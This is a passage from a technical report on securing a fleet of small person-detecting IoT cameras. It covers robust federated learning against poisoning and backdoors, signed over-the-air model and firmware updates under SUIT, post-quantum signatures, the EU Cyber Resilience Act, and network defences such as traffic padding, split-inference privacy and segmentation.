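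Each participant must do a lot of computation and send much larger messages than it would without protection. On one core of an Apple M4, a laptop-class chip, Ma and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds of computation for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. The messages were 166 KB and 660 KB, about 40 and 10 times the size of unprotected 32-bit updates. At the same rate, the example detector's 300,000 weights would take more than four and a half minutes on the M4 and longer on a Raspberry Pi, but the published settings do not cover updates of that size. A manufacturer could instead retrain only the detector's last layer. If that layer turns 256 values into two scores, it has 514 weights, including two constants.

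Other designs put the burden elsewhere:

- **Two servers.** ELSA splits the work between two servers and keeps honest updates private even if one of them is malicious. The two must not cooperate, which is hard to ensure if the same company runs both.
- **Encrypted filtering.** *PRoVeFL* (2026) applies robust filters to updates under homomorphic encryption. Its tests ran on a machine with 112 logical processors and 256 GB of memory, so they say little about the cost on a gateway.
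- **Proof of correct filtering.** In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server excludes updates that point in an unusual direction and publishes a proof that it applied the rule correctly. This protects participants from a server that secretly drops their updates.
- **Checking the software.** *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) verifies the training software on each participant instead of judging its updates. Such a check could admit the camera in the snow, but it would also admit a camera that an attacker has pointed at a staged scene.

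### Backdoors in federated learning

A hacked gateway can train its copy of the detector to ignore anyone wearing a yellow square while keeping it accurate on everything else. Averaging its update with updates from nine uncompromised gateways would reduce the change to a tenth of its size. The attacker can multiply the update by ten before sending it, so that the average contains the full backdoor.

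Norm bounding counters attacks that amplify a malicious update. The server measures the length of each update, treating its numbers as coordinates, and shrinks any update that exceeds a limit. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit that left 90% of honest updates unchanged stopped nearly all of these attacks. An attacker can stay below the limit and repeat a small change over many rounds, but this works only if the server selects the attacker often enough.

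Dang and colleagues describe experiments by Zawad and colleagues in which some backdoors became less effective as the participants' data became more varied. However, defences that look for overfitting also became less able to distinguish malicious updates from honest ones.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Many early studies assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. A quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and manipulate the updates directly. They simulated fleets of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round, and measured these accuracies with plain averaging:

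| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% | Manipulated updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for poisoned data, but losing ten percentage points of accuracy to one attacker in every 10,000 participants is serious. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because robust aggregation rules, including norm bounding, kept the loss below one point in most settings even when attackers made up 1% of participants.

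Published limits on the number of malicious devices may be too low for small IoT fleets. At an estimated price of about $25 per device, 0.1% of a 10,000-camera fleet would cost an attacker $250 and 1% would cost $2,500, if the attacker can register the cameras for training. If every gateway runs the same firmware, a remotely exploitable flaw in it could give an attacker a far larger share of the devices for less money.

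Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks in simulations with 100 participants, of whom 1% to 10% were malicious and ten were selected at random each round. Data, hardware and connections varied. Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, several still worked well on pictures and text, while three stayed weak on hospital records. One attack on shopping records worked when attackers made up a particular share of participants, but it also ruined the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which an operator would notice.

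In one argument, the paper overstates the protection that random selection offers. It gives a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds when the server selects 10% of participants, but that is the chance of one particular participant being selected in all five. If ten of the 100 participants are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

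A large fleet is vulnerable to an attacker who controls many of its devices. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 participants, with 1% selected per round, and its attacks did damage even though the malicious participants did not cooperate. But 20% of the participants were malicious, so an attacker would have to hack 2,000 devices to match the simulation, and about 20 of them would be selected in a typical round.

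Attackers can also raise their share of the participants by disconnecting honest ones. If three of ten gateways are hacked and the attacker disconnects four honest ones, half of the remaining six are malicious, and the median is no longer safe. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) used forged disconnection messages against physical clusters of Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson boards. The messages worked because the Wi-Fi network did not protect its control messages, and many IoT development boards do not fully support that protection. A server can refuse to combine updates when too few participants respond, but this lets the attacker stall the training.

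Few operators get such defences ready-made. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no stated protection against poisoning.

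## Updating firmware and models in the field

After retraining the detector, the manufacturer has to install it on thousands of cameras, many of them hard to reach. It normally uses an over-the-air update, which replaces a model or faulty firmware through the network. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution". An attacker who can subvert the update process can therefore take over every device that trusts it.

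Huckelberry and colleagues report that Minerva, an update system for small devices, sends firmware in clear text and verifies only a checksum, a short number that reveals transmission errors. An eavesdropper could copy the model from the traffic. An attacker who understood the protocol could also send altered firmware with a correct checksum, because calculating one requires no secret.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has designed a safer update method called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Moran's RFC 9019 describes its architecture. The central element is a manifest, signed metadata that lists what an update contains, which devices it is for and how to check it. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) specifies the manifest's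 format in detail.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer is releasing update number 42 for the example camera:

1. **Build.** Engineers combine the firmware and the model in one file and calculate its hash.
2. **Describe.** They create a manifest with the hash, the download address, identifiers for the manufacturer and the type of camera, and the sequence number 42.
3. **Sign.** The manufacturer signs the manifest with its private key and places the manifest and the firmware on a server.
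4. **Check the manifest.** The camera downloads the manifest and verifies the signature before interpreting anything else in it. It then checks the sequence number and the identifiers.
5. **Fetch.** The camera downloads the firmware, calculates its hash and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
6. **Install and start.** The camera stores the firmware and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first, repeats the checks as part of secure boot and starts the new version.
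7. **Report.** The camera sends its new version number to the manufacturer. If any check has failed, it keeps the old version.

Each problem stops at a different point:

| Problem | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Forged manifest | Signature check |
| Genuine manifest with altered firmware | Hash check after the download |
| Update for another type of camera | Manufacturer and device identifiers |
| Old version with known flaws | Sequence number |
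| Power cut | Intact old copy, or a record of the unfinished installation |

One signature protects both the manifest and the firmware because the signed manifest contains the firmware's hash. The server that stores them needs no special trust, because an attacker who breaks into it can withhold an update but cannot change one without the signing key. Checking the signature first also protects the software that interprets the manifest from malformed data that an attacker might use to try to crash it.

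A device can require more than one signature. Moran gives the example of critical infrastructure, where a device might reject firmware unless both its author and the operator have signed it. The owner of the block of flats could use the same arrangement to test new versions before they reach the door cameras.

### Old versions

A rollback attack makes a device accept an old, validly signed version with known flaws. The signature check cannot stop this because the manufacturer did sign that version, so the device must also check the sequence number. For example, a camera running number 42 must reject number 41.

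This rule protects a device less well if it has been off for a long time. Suppose a camera has spent a year in a storeroom with version 30, while the rest of the fleet has moved to 42. If version 38 has a known flaw, an attacker can offer it to the stored camera, which will accept it because it is genuine and newer than version 30. The IETF lists old firmware on an offline device as a separate threat. The manifest format lets the manufacturer set an expiry time, but a camera that has just started may not know the date and would have to get it from a server it can authenticate.

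Automatic recovery gives attackers another opening. If the newest version crashes or fails its checks, the format allows a device to return to an earlier one. An attacker who can make version 42 crash, perhaps with malformed network messages, might bring back a flaw that 42 had repaired. Moran and colleagues let the manufacturer decide whether to allow this, and note that a trusted execution environment, a processor-protected area for sensitive code, may have to stop instead. But a door camera that stops working is also a security failure. One compromise is to allow a return to the previous version, but never to one older than the last security repair.

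### Power cuts and the second copy

A power cut is more dangerous during installation than during the download, when the old firmware is still in place. Most simple microcontrollers run code directly from flash at a fixed address, so the bootloader has to swap the old and new versions. If the power fails during the swap, neither version is complete. The bootloader can record each finished step in a journal in flash and continue from there when the power returns. It can also start a small recovery program that only fetches and installs an update.

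The safest arrangement is to keep two complete versions, but this takes a lot of storage. In the earlier budget for the DISCO board, the detector and all other software take up 532 KB before any security code. Two copies need 1,064 KB, which is more than the board's 1,024 KB. The NUCLEO board has 2 MB, which is plenty.

Separating the model from the rest of the firmware would help on the smaller board. The detector's weights take 325 KB and everything else takes 207 KB. A single spare area of 325 KB could hold a new version of either, and it would fit in the 492 KB that the budget left free. However, the camera could not prepare a new model and new firmware at the same time, which matters when each works only with the other.

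The update software is much smaller. Huckelberry and colleagues consider 55 KB of network, update and cryptographic code viable. The code comes from RIOT-ML, a version of the RIOT operating system for machine learning on small devices, and takes up 5.4% of 1 MB of storage. The budget already includes 40 KB for a network stack, so this code may add only about 15 KB. Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, measured a similar total of 52.5 KB for a basic RIOT firmware with SUIT, along with 16.3 KB of RAM. There is therefore no good reason to let a microcontroller with 1 MB of storage accept unsigned updates.

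### Is SUIT a finished standard?

RFC 9019 is an informational document, and the SUIT manifest format was still a draft in June 2026, although Huckelberry and colleagues call SUIT the IETF standard for model updates. In early September, the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page listed the June version as queued for publication but held up by a reference to another unfinished document. Drafts on encryption, required algorithms and status reports were in the same queue, and a draft on managing updates was still under review.

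Manufacturers can already use SUIT, as RIOT shows, and major changes to it are unlikely at this stage. But if devices shipped with an earlier draft of SUIT built into a bootloader that cannot be replaced, their manufacturer may have to keep producing manifests in the old format for as long as the devices last.

### What is different about a model

Firmware needs an update when somebody finds a flaw or wants a new function. A model can also get worse even if its file stays the same, because conditions change. Raghuwanshi and colleagues describe this problem, known as concept drift, as a mismatch between the training data and the data a device receives in operation. For example, a detector trained in summer may do badly when people wear thick coats and carry umbrellas.

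*Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (2023) describes one such repair. The researchers concluded from a device's anomaly detector readings that it was moving up and down, a movement missing from its training data. They recorded examples in a laboratory, added the movement as a new class and compiled the retrained model into new firmware for delivery over the air. They expected to repeat the process as conditions changed.

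Frequent updates can wear out a device's storage, as *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* warns, but the risk depends on how often the device saves a new model. Saving one a day for ten years takes 3,650 erasures, well below the limit of 10,000 assumed earlier for ordinary flash. A device that trains its own model and saves it every few minutes would reach that limit in weeks.

Radio time is a bigger constraint. Banegas and colleagues estimate that sending 50 KB takes 30 to 60 seconds on a low-power IEEE 802.15.4 link, the kind Zigbee uses. The detector's 325 KB would take three to seven minutes, and the full 532 KB up to eleven. *Firmware over-the-air programming techniques for IoT networks* (Arakadakis, Charalampidis and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that send only the differences between two versions. These methods work well when a programmer has changed a few functions, but they may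 save little after full retraining, which can change almost every weight slightly.

### Replacing part of a model

RIOT-ML can replace the model, or even a single layer of it, without replacing the rest of the firmware. If the detector's last layer has 514 weights, as in the earlier federated learning example, an update to that layer is about half a kilobyte and, with a small manifest, arrives in roughly a second.

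Such a small change also limits what the model can learn. Raghuwanshi and colleagues report an experiment that adapted a small image model to eight datasets by different methods. Training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 72% for training selected weights throughout the network. A new last layer may be enough to adjust the detector's threshold for snow, but it cannot recover details that the earlier layers discard.

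A layer must also match the layers around it. If a camera missed an earlier update and combines its old layers with a new last layer, the assembled model may give meaningless answers even if every file has a valid signature. The manifest should therefore specify the layer's base model. After installation, the camera should check the hash of the complete model, not just the part it received.

The code around a model can also change separately. *Femto-Containers* (Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues, 2022) runs small functions in a protected area of a microcontroller and replaces them through SUIT manifests, without changing the firmware. The software that runs these functions takes only 4.4 KB of storage and 0.6 KB of RAM, but the functions are much slower than ordinary compiled code. A checksum over 360 bytes took 2.1 milliseconds instead of 0.027. At that rate, processing every pixel of a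 320 by 240 picture would take nearly half a second. The method suits a rule such as "send an alert after three detections in a row" better than it suits image processing.

### Matching the model with its preprocessing

Besides shrinking each picture, the firmware converts its brightness values to the form the model expects. A mismatch at this point can ruin a perfectly good model. Suppose the detector expects numbers from −128 to 127, so the firmware should subtract 128 from each brightness level. Older firmware passes on the original byte instead, and the model reads it as a signed number:

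| Brightness level | Number the model expects | Number it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (dark) | −78 | 50 |
| 200 (bright) | 72 | −56 |

The dark pixel now looks brighter than the bright one. No signature or hash check would detect the mistake, because nobody has altered either file.

The SUIT format lets a manufacturer group parts that have to change together. A device that supports such groups should check that an update covers every part in the group. For parts that change separately, *SUIT Update Management Extensions* (Moran and Takayama, 2026), one of the unfinished drafts, defines version numbers that software can compare. A model's manifest could then require firmware 2.3 or later. This works only if the engineers remember to raise the version number when they change the preprocessing. The model file can also list the image size and value range it expects, so that the firmware can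 reject a model if it cannot supply the right input.

### Testing before release

Engineers should test the exact 8-bit file they are going to sign. Average accuracy can hide the effect of quantisation. If quantisation corrects 16 mistakes in 1,000 test pictures and introduces 20 new ones, 36 answers have changed but accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The two person detectors in *Breaking TinyML* differ in accuracy by the same amount. If most of the new mistakes involve people far from the camera, the update has made an existing weakness worse. Separate results for distance, light and weather would reveal this.

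The model also has to run properly on the real hardware. *U-TOE* (2023) presents a toolkit that converts a model to C code, loads it onto a microcontroller board and measures its performance there. It can measure the whole model or individual operations, which helps engineers find slow steps. A manufacturer with several hardware versions in its fleet needs to repeat the test on each version.

*Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025) distinguishes controlled tests before deployment from monitoring under real conditions. Both are necessary because a laboratory cannot reproduce every condition a device will meet in the field, though neither is likely to reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

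### Tests on the camera and staged release

After installing a model, the camera can run it on a few stored pictures and compare the scores with the data centre's scores for the same pictures. The pictures should pass through the camera's own preprocessing, or the test won't detect the mismatch described above. At 77 KB per picture, the smaller board has room for only a couple alongside a spare model, but the gateway can supply more. The test can reveal a damaged model or wrong number format, but a handful of pictures is too few to detect a fall in accuracy from 86% to 83%.

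Detecting a fall of that size takes many labelled pictures. To estimate an accuracy of about 86% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.01² ≈ 4,600 pictures

The number assumes that the pictures are independent. Thousands of nearly identical frames from one doorway would tell the manufacturer much less.

A staged release limits the damage while the manufacturer collects this evidence. It might update 100 of its 10,000 cameras, wait a week, expand to 1,000 and then update the rest. The early group should include every hardware version and a range of locations.

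During the wait, the manufacturer can compare alerts from updated cameras with alerts from similar cameras that still run the old model. If 100 cameras normally send 20 alerts a day each, the daily total of 2,000 would typically vary by about 45 by chance if alerts were independent, so a fall of 200 would deserve investigation. Comparing both groups on the same days reduces the influence of weather and holidays. Fewer alerts could mean fewer false alarms or more missed people, so someone still has to check the images.

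If storage and privacy rules allow, a camera can also run both models on the same pictures for a while, acting only on the old model's answers. It then uploads the pictures on which the models disagree. This roughly doubles the energy used for inference, but people have to label only the uploaded pictures. The method misses any errors that both models share.

Running mixed software versions across a fleet can also cause problems. Arakadakis and colleagues warn that applications that combine readings from many devices may fail while some devices run new software and others run old. A building manager comparing alert counts from two entrances might mistake a change of model for a change in the number of visitors.

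### When to go back

A camera should automatically return to its previous version if the new one repeatedly crashes, cannot connect to the update server or fails the stored-picture test. The connection matters most, because a camera that has lost it cannot receive a fix. The manufacturer needs to decide how to handle less obvious problems, such as a suspicious fall in alerts.

The sequence number prevents the manufacturer from undoing an update by sending the old manifest again. If model 42 turns out to be bad, the manufacturer has to release the old weights under a new manifest with number 43. The cameras treat it as a normal update, and an attacker gains no general way to return them to earlier versions.

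Rolling back a model is safer when the model and the firmware have separate sequence numbers. Otherwise, restoring last month's detector might also restore a security flaw that newer firmware had fixed. The older model must still work with the current firmware's preprocessing, so the manufacturer should test that combination before it has to roll back a device.

Some devices adjust their own models, which makes these decisions harder. Raghuwanshi and colleagues report a method that trained a small image model with 141 KB of memory, compared with 2,939 KB for ordinary training. The method would fit in the 189 KB available to the detector in the earlier budget. But each camera would then have a different model, with a hash the manufacturer never signed. The camera would need a signed factory version to return to and a set of test pictures that local training cannot alter.

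### Energy for an interrupted update

Devices that run on harvested energy may lose power several times during one update. Raghuwanshi and colleagues compare two methods for updating LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits:

| Method | Energy to restart after an interruption | Result with a 10 mF capacitor |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRa | about 67.5 mJ | did not finish |
| Method by Wei and colleagues | about 2.5 mJ | finished in about 1.35 seconds |

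FLoRa collects all the new code in RAM before installing it, so after a power failure the device has to collect the code again. The other method divides the update into small blocks, saves its progress when the voltage gets low, and installs each block without restarting the device.

The 27-fold difference hardly matters for a camera with a battery. The 1,000 milliampere-hour battery from the earlier calculation, at an assumed 3.7 volts, holds enough energy for almost 200,000 FLoRa restarts at 67.5 mJ each. A 10-millifarad capacitor at an assumed 3.3 volts stores only ½ × 0.01 × 3.3² = 0.054 joules, or 54 mJ. That is too little for one FLoRa restart, which may explain why FLoRa never finished.

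A camera that installs an update in small blocks cannot easily check the complete file first. It can calculate the final hash only when the last block has arrived, and by then it may have overwritten much of the old model. The manifest could include a hash for each block, which would let the camera reject forged blocks before installing them. An interruption would still leave a mixture of two models, so the camera should not use the model until the update is complete.

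### Signatures that resist quantum computers

If the cameras use today's common elliptic-curve signatures, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the manufacturer's private key from the public key in every camera. An attacker could then sign firmware for the whole fleet. Moran therefore recommends post-quantum signatures for bootloader code that nobody can change later. In 2021, he gave 2030 as a worst-case estimate of when such an attack could be possible.

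Banegas and colleagues measured several methods on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with 256 KB of RAM and 1 MB of storage:

| Method | Time to verify | RAM (stack) | Code | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, fast version | 40 ms | 1.9 KB | 13.9 KB | 64 bytes |
| Ed25519, compact version | 1,953 ms | 1.3 KB | 5.1 KB | 64 bytes |
| Falcon | 15 ms | 4.7 KB | 57.6 KB | 666 bytes |
| Dilithium | 53 ms | 36.1 KB | 11.7 KB | 2,420 bytes |
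| Dilithium, partly precomputed | 23 ms | 19.5 KB | 26.7 KB | 2,420 bytes |
| LMS | 123 ms | 1.6 KB | 12.9 KB | 4,756 bytes |

Ed25519 is a conventional elliptic-curve method, and the other three are post-quantum. All four are fast enough, since even the slowest takes little time compared with the minutes needed for radio transfer. Memory is a bigger constraint. Dilithium, which later became the basis of the US standard ML-DSA, needs over a third of the 107 KB of RAM left in the earlier budget, but the camera can free some memory by pausing the detector while it checks an update.

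The researchers recommend LMS for small firmware updates that include the cryptographic code, mainly because Falcon would more than double the size of the firmware. This comparison overstates the storage Falcon needs, because its 57.6 KB includes code for creating signatures, which a camera never does. On another microcontroller, with a RISC-V processor, the verification code alone took 11.1 KB. At that size, Falcon would compete well with LMS on storage, and its signature is much shorter.

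The advantage of LMS is that its security depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. But each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times, and the manufacturer must never use the same part of the key twice. The signature size in the experiment matches a configuration that allows 1,024 signatures, enough for almost 20 years of weekly updates. Test versions and separate product lines would use up the signatures faster.

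Signature size also affects partial updates. An LMS signature adds about 1.4% to the transfer of a complete 325 KB detector, but it is about nine times as large as the weights of a new half-kilobyte last layer. A manufacturer that plans frequent small updates has a reason to prefer Falcon, or to group several changes under one manifest.

A camera can change signature methods later if it has room. The SUIT format allows several signatures on one manifest, so old cameras can verify the conventional signature while new cameras verify the post-quantum one. An attacker who can forge the conventional signature can still fool the old cameras.

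### Keeping the model secret in transit

Signing an update does not hide the model inside it, so anyone who can download a signed but unencrypted update gets an exact copy without opening a camera or sending it 50,000 queries. Encryption is optional in SUIT. The draft *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) lists machine learning models among the files it covers.

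Under that draft, the manufacturer encrypts the update with a symmetric key and protects that key with either the device's public key or a key installed on the device beforehand. Even if each device has its own key, a thief who extracts one camera's key can decrypt that camera's copy of the model.

### Devices that nobody updates

Update practices reported in published research often differ greatly from SUIT. Bradley and Barrera (2022), in *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, examined network traffic that other researchers had recorded in 2019 from 55 types of consumer device. They could read unencrypted web traffic from 35 of them and found signs of update checks in nine.

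A D-Link camera, an Amcrest camera and a Belkin WeMo plug fetched update information over unprotected connections. The researchers downloaded firmware from the addresses they found and saw no signatures or checksums. The D-Link camera's firmware dated from about 2014 and contained a Linux kernel from 2009. The WeMo plug also had an update command that other devices on the local network could use, and earlier researchers had installed their own firmware through it.

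Apple TV also used unencrypted connections for update information and downloads, but added signatures and a measurement of the file. According to Apple's documentation, the device then sends measurements of its software to Apple, which returns an authorisation containing the device's chip number and an anti-replay value, so an old authorisation cannot approve a later installation. However, the certificate used to sign the update information had expired in 2018, even though the information included updates from 2020.

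Bradley and Barrera conclude that vendors do not follow best practice, but their evidence supports this for several products, not for the whole market. Most devices encrypted their traffic, so the researchers could not tell whether those updates had signatures. They also worked from recordings and did not attack the devices. The data are old, but the problem persists in Flock's cameras, whose Android security fixes stopped at June 2018.

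Even manufacturers that issue updates can be slow. Bradley and Barrera cite a study of 122 firmware files in which vendors took months to repair serious flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One vendor took nearly 1,500 days, about four years. During that time, attackers could read the published description of a flaw and look for devices that still had it.

An owner cannot fix such a device alone. The owner can restrict its network access, which reduces the opportunities for attack, or replace it, which removes the problem but costs money. An unpatched camera can still detect people well, so the owner may see no reason to do either.

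### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, gives manufacturers a legal duty to deal with vulnerabilities. It covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and cars that have their own rules. The Act took effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
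| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply, including support periods |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

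The support period must last at least five years unless people are expected to use the product for less time, and it should be longer if they can reasonably be expected to use it for longer. A manufacturer that sells a door camera designed for ten years of service would struggle to justify ending support after five. Manufacturers must also tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later.

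Manufacturers must normally provide security updates free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from changes in function. This favours keeping the model and the firmware in separate files. If the only fix for a flaw in the network code also installs a new detection model, a customer who distrusts the model may refuse the fix.

The Act is less clear about failures of the model itself. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A bug in the update code clearly fits. A detector's susceptibility to a printed pattern that hides a person might also fit, but an ordinary mistake in fog probably would not, because nobody is exploiting it. Manufacturers will have 24 hours after hearing about an attack to decide whether the weakness involved counts as a vulnerability.

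The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the support duties apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. A camera sold in 2026 could therefore remain in use until 2036 without the Act ever requiring a security update for it.

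## Attacks and defences on the network between device and data centre

An owner who cannot repair an old camera can still control which machines it communicates with. The same controls limit the damage when a newer camera turns out to have a previously unknown flaw.

### The camera's route to the cloud

An alert from the example camera crosses four stretches of network. The table assumes that TLS protects it from the camera to the manufacturer's cloud:

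| Stretch | Who may be listening | What they can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | anyone in range | hardware addresses, message sizes and times |
| Gateway | whoever controls it | server address, message sizes and times |
| Building or company network | an intruder on another machine | the same |
| Internet | internet providers | the building's and server's addresses, message sizes and times |

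Many gateways end the encrypted connection themselves because they have to read the alerts or analyse the pictures. An intruder on such a gateway can read and change all the data before passing it on.

Wi-Fi encryption does not always protect a device from others on the same network. Under WPA2-Personal, the common version in which all devices share one password, anyone who knows the password and records a device joining the network can calculate that device's session key. An attacker who has hacked a light bulb could therefore use its stored password to read the traffic of a camera that relies on Wi-Fi encryption alone. WPA3 prevents this, but older devices may not support it.

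An intruder on the local network can also send false answers to address queries, so that other machines route their traffic through the intruder's computer. A camera will refuse the connection if it checks the server's certificate. Gillot and colleagues skipped this check in their timing tests, and a camera that does the same will send its pictures to the intruder over a properly encrypted link.

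### False readings and impersonated devices

Someone who can send messages in the camera's name can report an empty doorway while a burglar walks through it. A hardware address does not prevent this, because anyone can copy one. The camera instead attaches a tag, calculated from a secret key, a counter and the reading:

tag = MAC(key, counter, reading)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result, the tag, nobody can predict without the key. The gateway recalculates the tag and accepts the message only if the tags match and the message's counter is higher than the last one accepted. If an attacker records message 1,041 and sends it again, the tag is correct, but the gateway rejects the message because it has already accepted that number. TLS blocks such replays automatically within a connection. A device that uses its own format has to keep the counter through a power cut.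 Writing every value to flash would wear out the memory, so the device can save every thousandth value and skip ahead by a thousand when it restarts.

Cryptography cannot guarantee that a message arrives. If an attacker jams the camera's radio, the gateway receives nothing, just as when nobody passes through the doorway, unless the camera also sends regular heartbeat messages whose absence triggers an alarm. A hacked camera is harder to detect because it can attach valid authentication tags to false readings. The gateway would need a second source to compare against, such as a door sensor that records 40 openings on a day when the camera reports nobody.

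### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides the contents of a message but normally not its length. If a status message takes 100 bytes and an alert with a picture takes 20 KB, an observer can count the alerts without decrypting any of them.

*Packet-Level Signatures for Smart Home Devices* (Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that learns to recognise events, such as a plug switching on, from short sequences of packet lengths and directions. It detected more than 97% of events on average, across devices including plugs, thermostats and cameras. The sequences were rare enough to stand out among hundreds of millions of other packets.

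Sending messages of equal length at fixed times would hide the alerts but use a lot of data. If the camera normally sends 20 alerts a day, totalling 400 KB, sending 20 KB every ten seconds would use 173 MB a day, over 400 times as much, and could delay an alert by up to ten seconds. In *Spying on the Smart Home*, Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues (2017) found that 40 KB per second of extra traffic was enough to hide activities in a home from a passive observer, which they consider acceptable for many households. A wired gateway can send the resulting 3.5 GB or so a day, but a battery-powered camera or a metered mobile connection cannot. The gateway is therefore the better place to add the padding, although a neighbour listening to the radio link would still see the original pattern.

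### Splitting the detector between camera and server

In split inference, the device runs the first layers of a model and sends the intermediate values to a server, which runs the rest. This lets the device use a larger model than it could run alone, while the original input stays on the device. Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) chose the split automatically in *Neurosurgeon* and got answers 3.1 times faster on average than sending all the data to a data centre. They used a mobile processor far more powerful than a microcontroller.

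The reference person detector is a small version of MobileNet, a family of image networks. Its layer sizes determine how much the camera would send, at one byte per value:

| Where the camera stops | Values | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer (the picture itself) | 96 × 96 × 3 | 27,648 |
| After the first layer | 48 × 48 × 8 | 18,432 |
| After the next stage | 48 × 48 × 16 | 36,864 |
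| Early middle | 12 × 12 × 64 | 9,216 |
| Late middle | 6 × 6 × 128 | 4,608 |
| Before the last layer | 256 | 256 |

A server can often work backwards from intermediate values to the original picture, even though the values look nothing like it. Suppose a layer turns two pixels, a and b, into a + b and a − b. If the server receives 0.8 and 0.4, it adds them and halves the result to find that a is 0.6, so b is 0.2. Neural networks usually also replace negative values with zero. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the server receives 0.8 and 0, and learns only that the pixels sum to 0.8 and that b is at least as bright as a. Each further layer discards more detail in this way.

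He, Zhang and Lee (2019) carried out such attacks in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*. A server that knows the device's layers can adjust a random picture until those layers produce the values it received, much as an attacker can do with a federated learning update. He, Zhang and Lee also recovered pictures without knowing the layers or being able to query them, by training a substitute. The copies were accurate when the device ran only the first few layers and got worse as it ran more.

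For the example camera, splitting involves a trade-off between privacy and saved work. Stopping after the first layer saves the camera the most work but reveals the most. Stopping after the second stage is even worse for the network, because that stage produces more data than the original picture. Stopping before the last layer reveals far less, but by then the camera has done nearly all the calculations and might as well finish. The middle splits send a sixth to a third as much data as the original picture and still reveal roughly where things are.

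The camera can also add random noise to the values. Suppose the server detects people using a single value, which is 0 when no person is present and 1 when one is, with a threshold of 0.5. Normally distributed noise makes 2% of the answers wrong if its standard deviation is 0.25, 16% if it is 0.5 and 31% if it is 1. A real network combines many values, so it tolerates more noise in each.

*Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) reduces the loss of accuracy by learning which noise disturbs the answer least. Across six networks, it cut the mutual information between the input and the transmitted values by 74.7%, with a 1.58% loss of accuracy. Mutual information measures how much, on average, the transmitted values reduce uncertainty about the input, so the remaining quarter could still reveal someone's face.

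A fixed camera sends nearly the same scene repeatedly, so the server could average many messages to cancel most of the noise. This would reveal the doorway and any bicycle that stands there all day, but not a person who passes once. TLS protects the values from outsiders, so noise is worth adding mainly when the owner distrusts the server.

### Separating machines

Lateral movement means using one compromised machine to break into others. The Mirai malware of 2016 spread among cameras, routers and similar devices by trying factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts the peak at 600,000 infected devices. On a building's internal network, an intruder may find the password for the next machine stored on the first.

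Suppose a building has 20 cameras, a gateway and 12 office computers. On a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, there are 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If the cameras may exchange traffic only with the gateway, and the office computers only with each other, 172 possible connections remain. A hacked camera can then reach one machine instead of 32. The gateway can still reach every camera, so it needs the fastest updates and should run the fewest services.

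Such separation, called segmentation, has to include the radio link. Two cameras on the same Wi-Fi access point can exchange traffic without going through the router, and the router's rules do not affect that traffic. The access point needs its own rule to isolate the cameras from each other.

Writing rules for every product takes a lot of work, so RFC 8520, *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), lets manufacturers supply them. The process has three steps:

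1. When the camera joins the network, it sends a web address for its traffic profile.
2. A management program on the network downloads the profile and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. The program turns the profile into rules for the local switches and access points.

The example camera's profile could allow only two encrypted connections, one to its gateway and one to the update server. The profile does not need to contain the gateway's address, because it can refer to "my controller" and let the building's administrator specify which machine that is.

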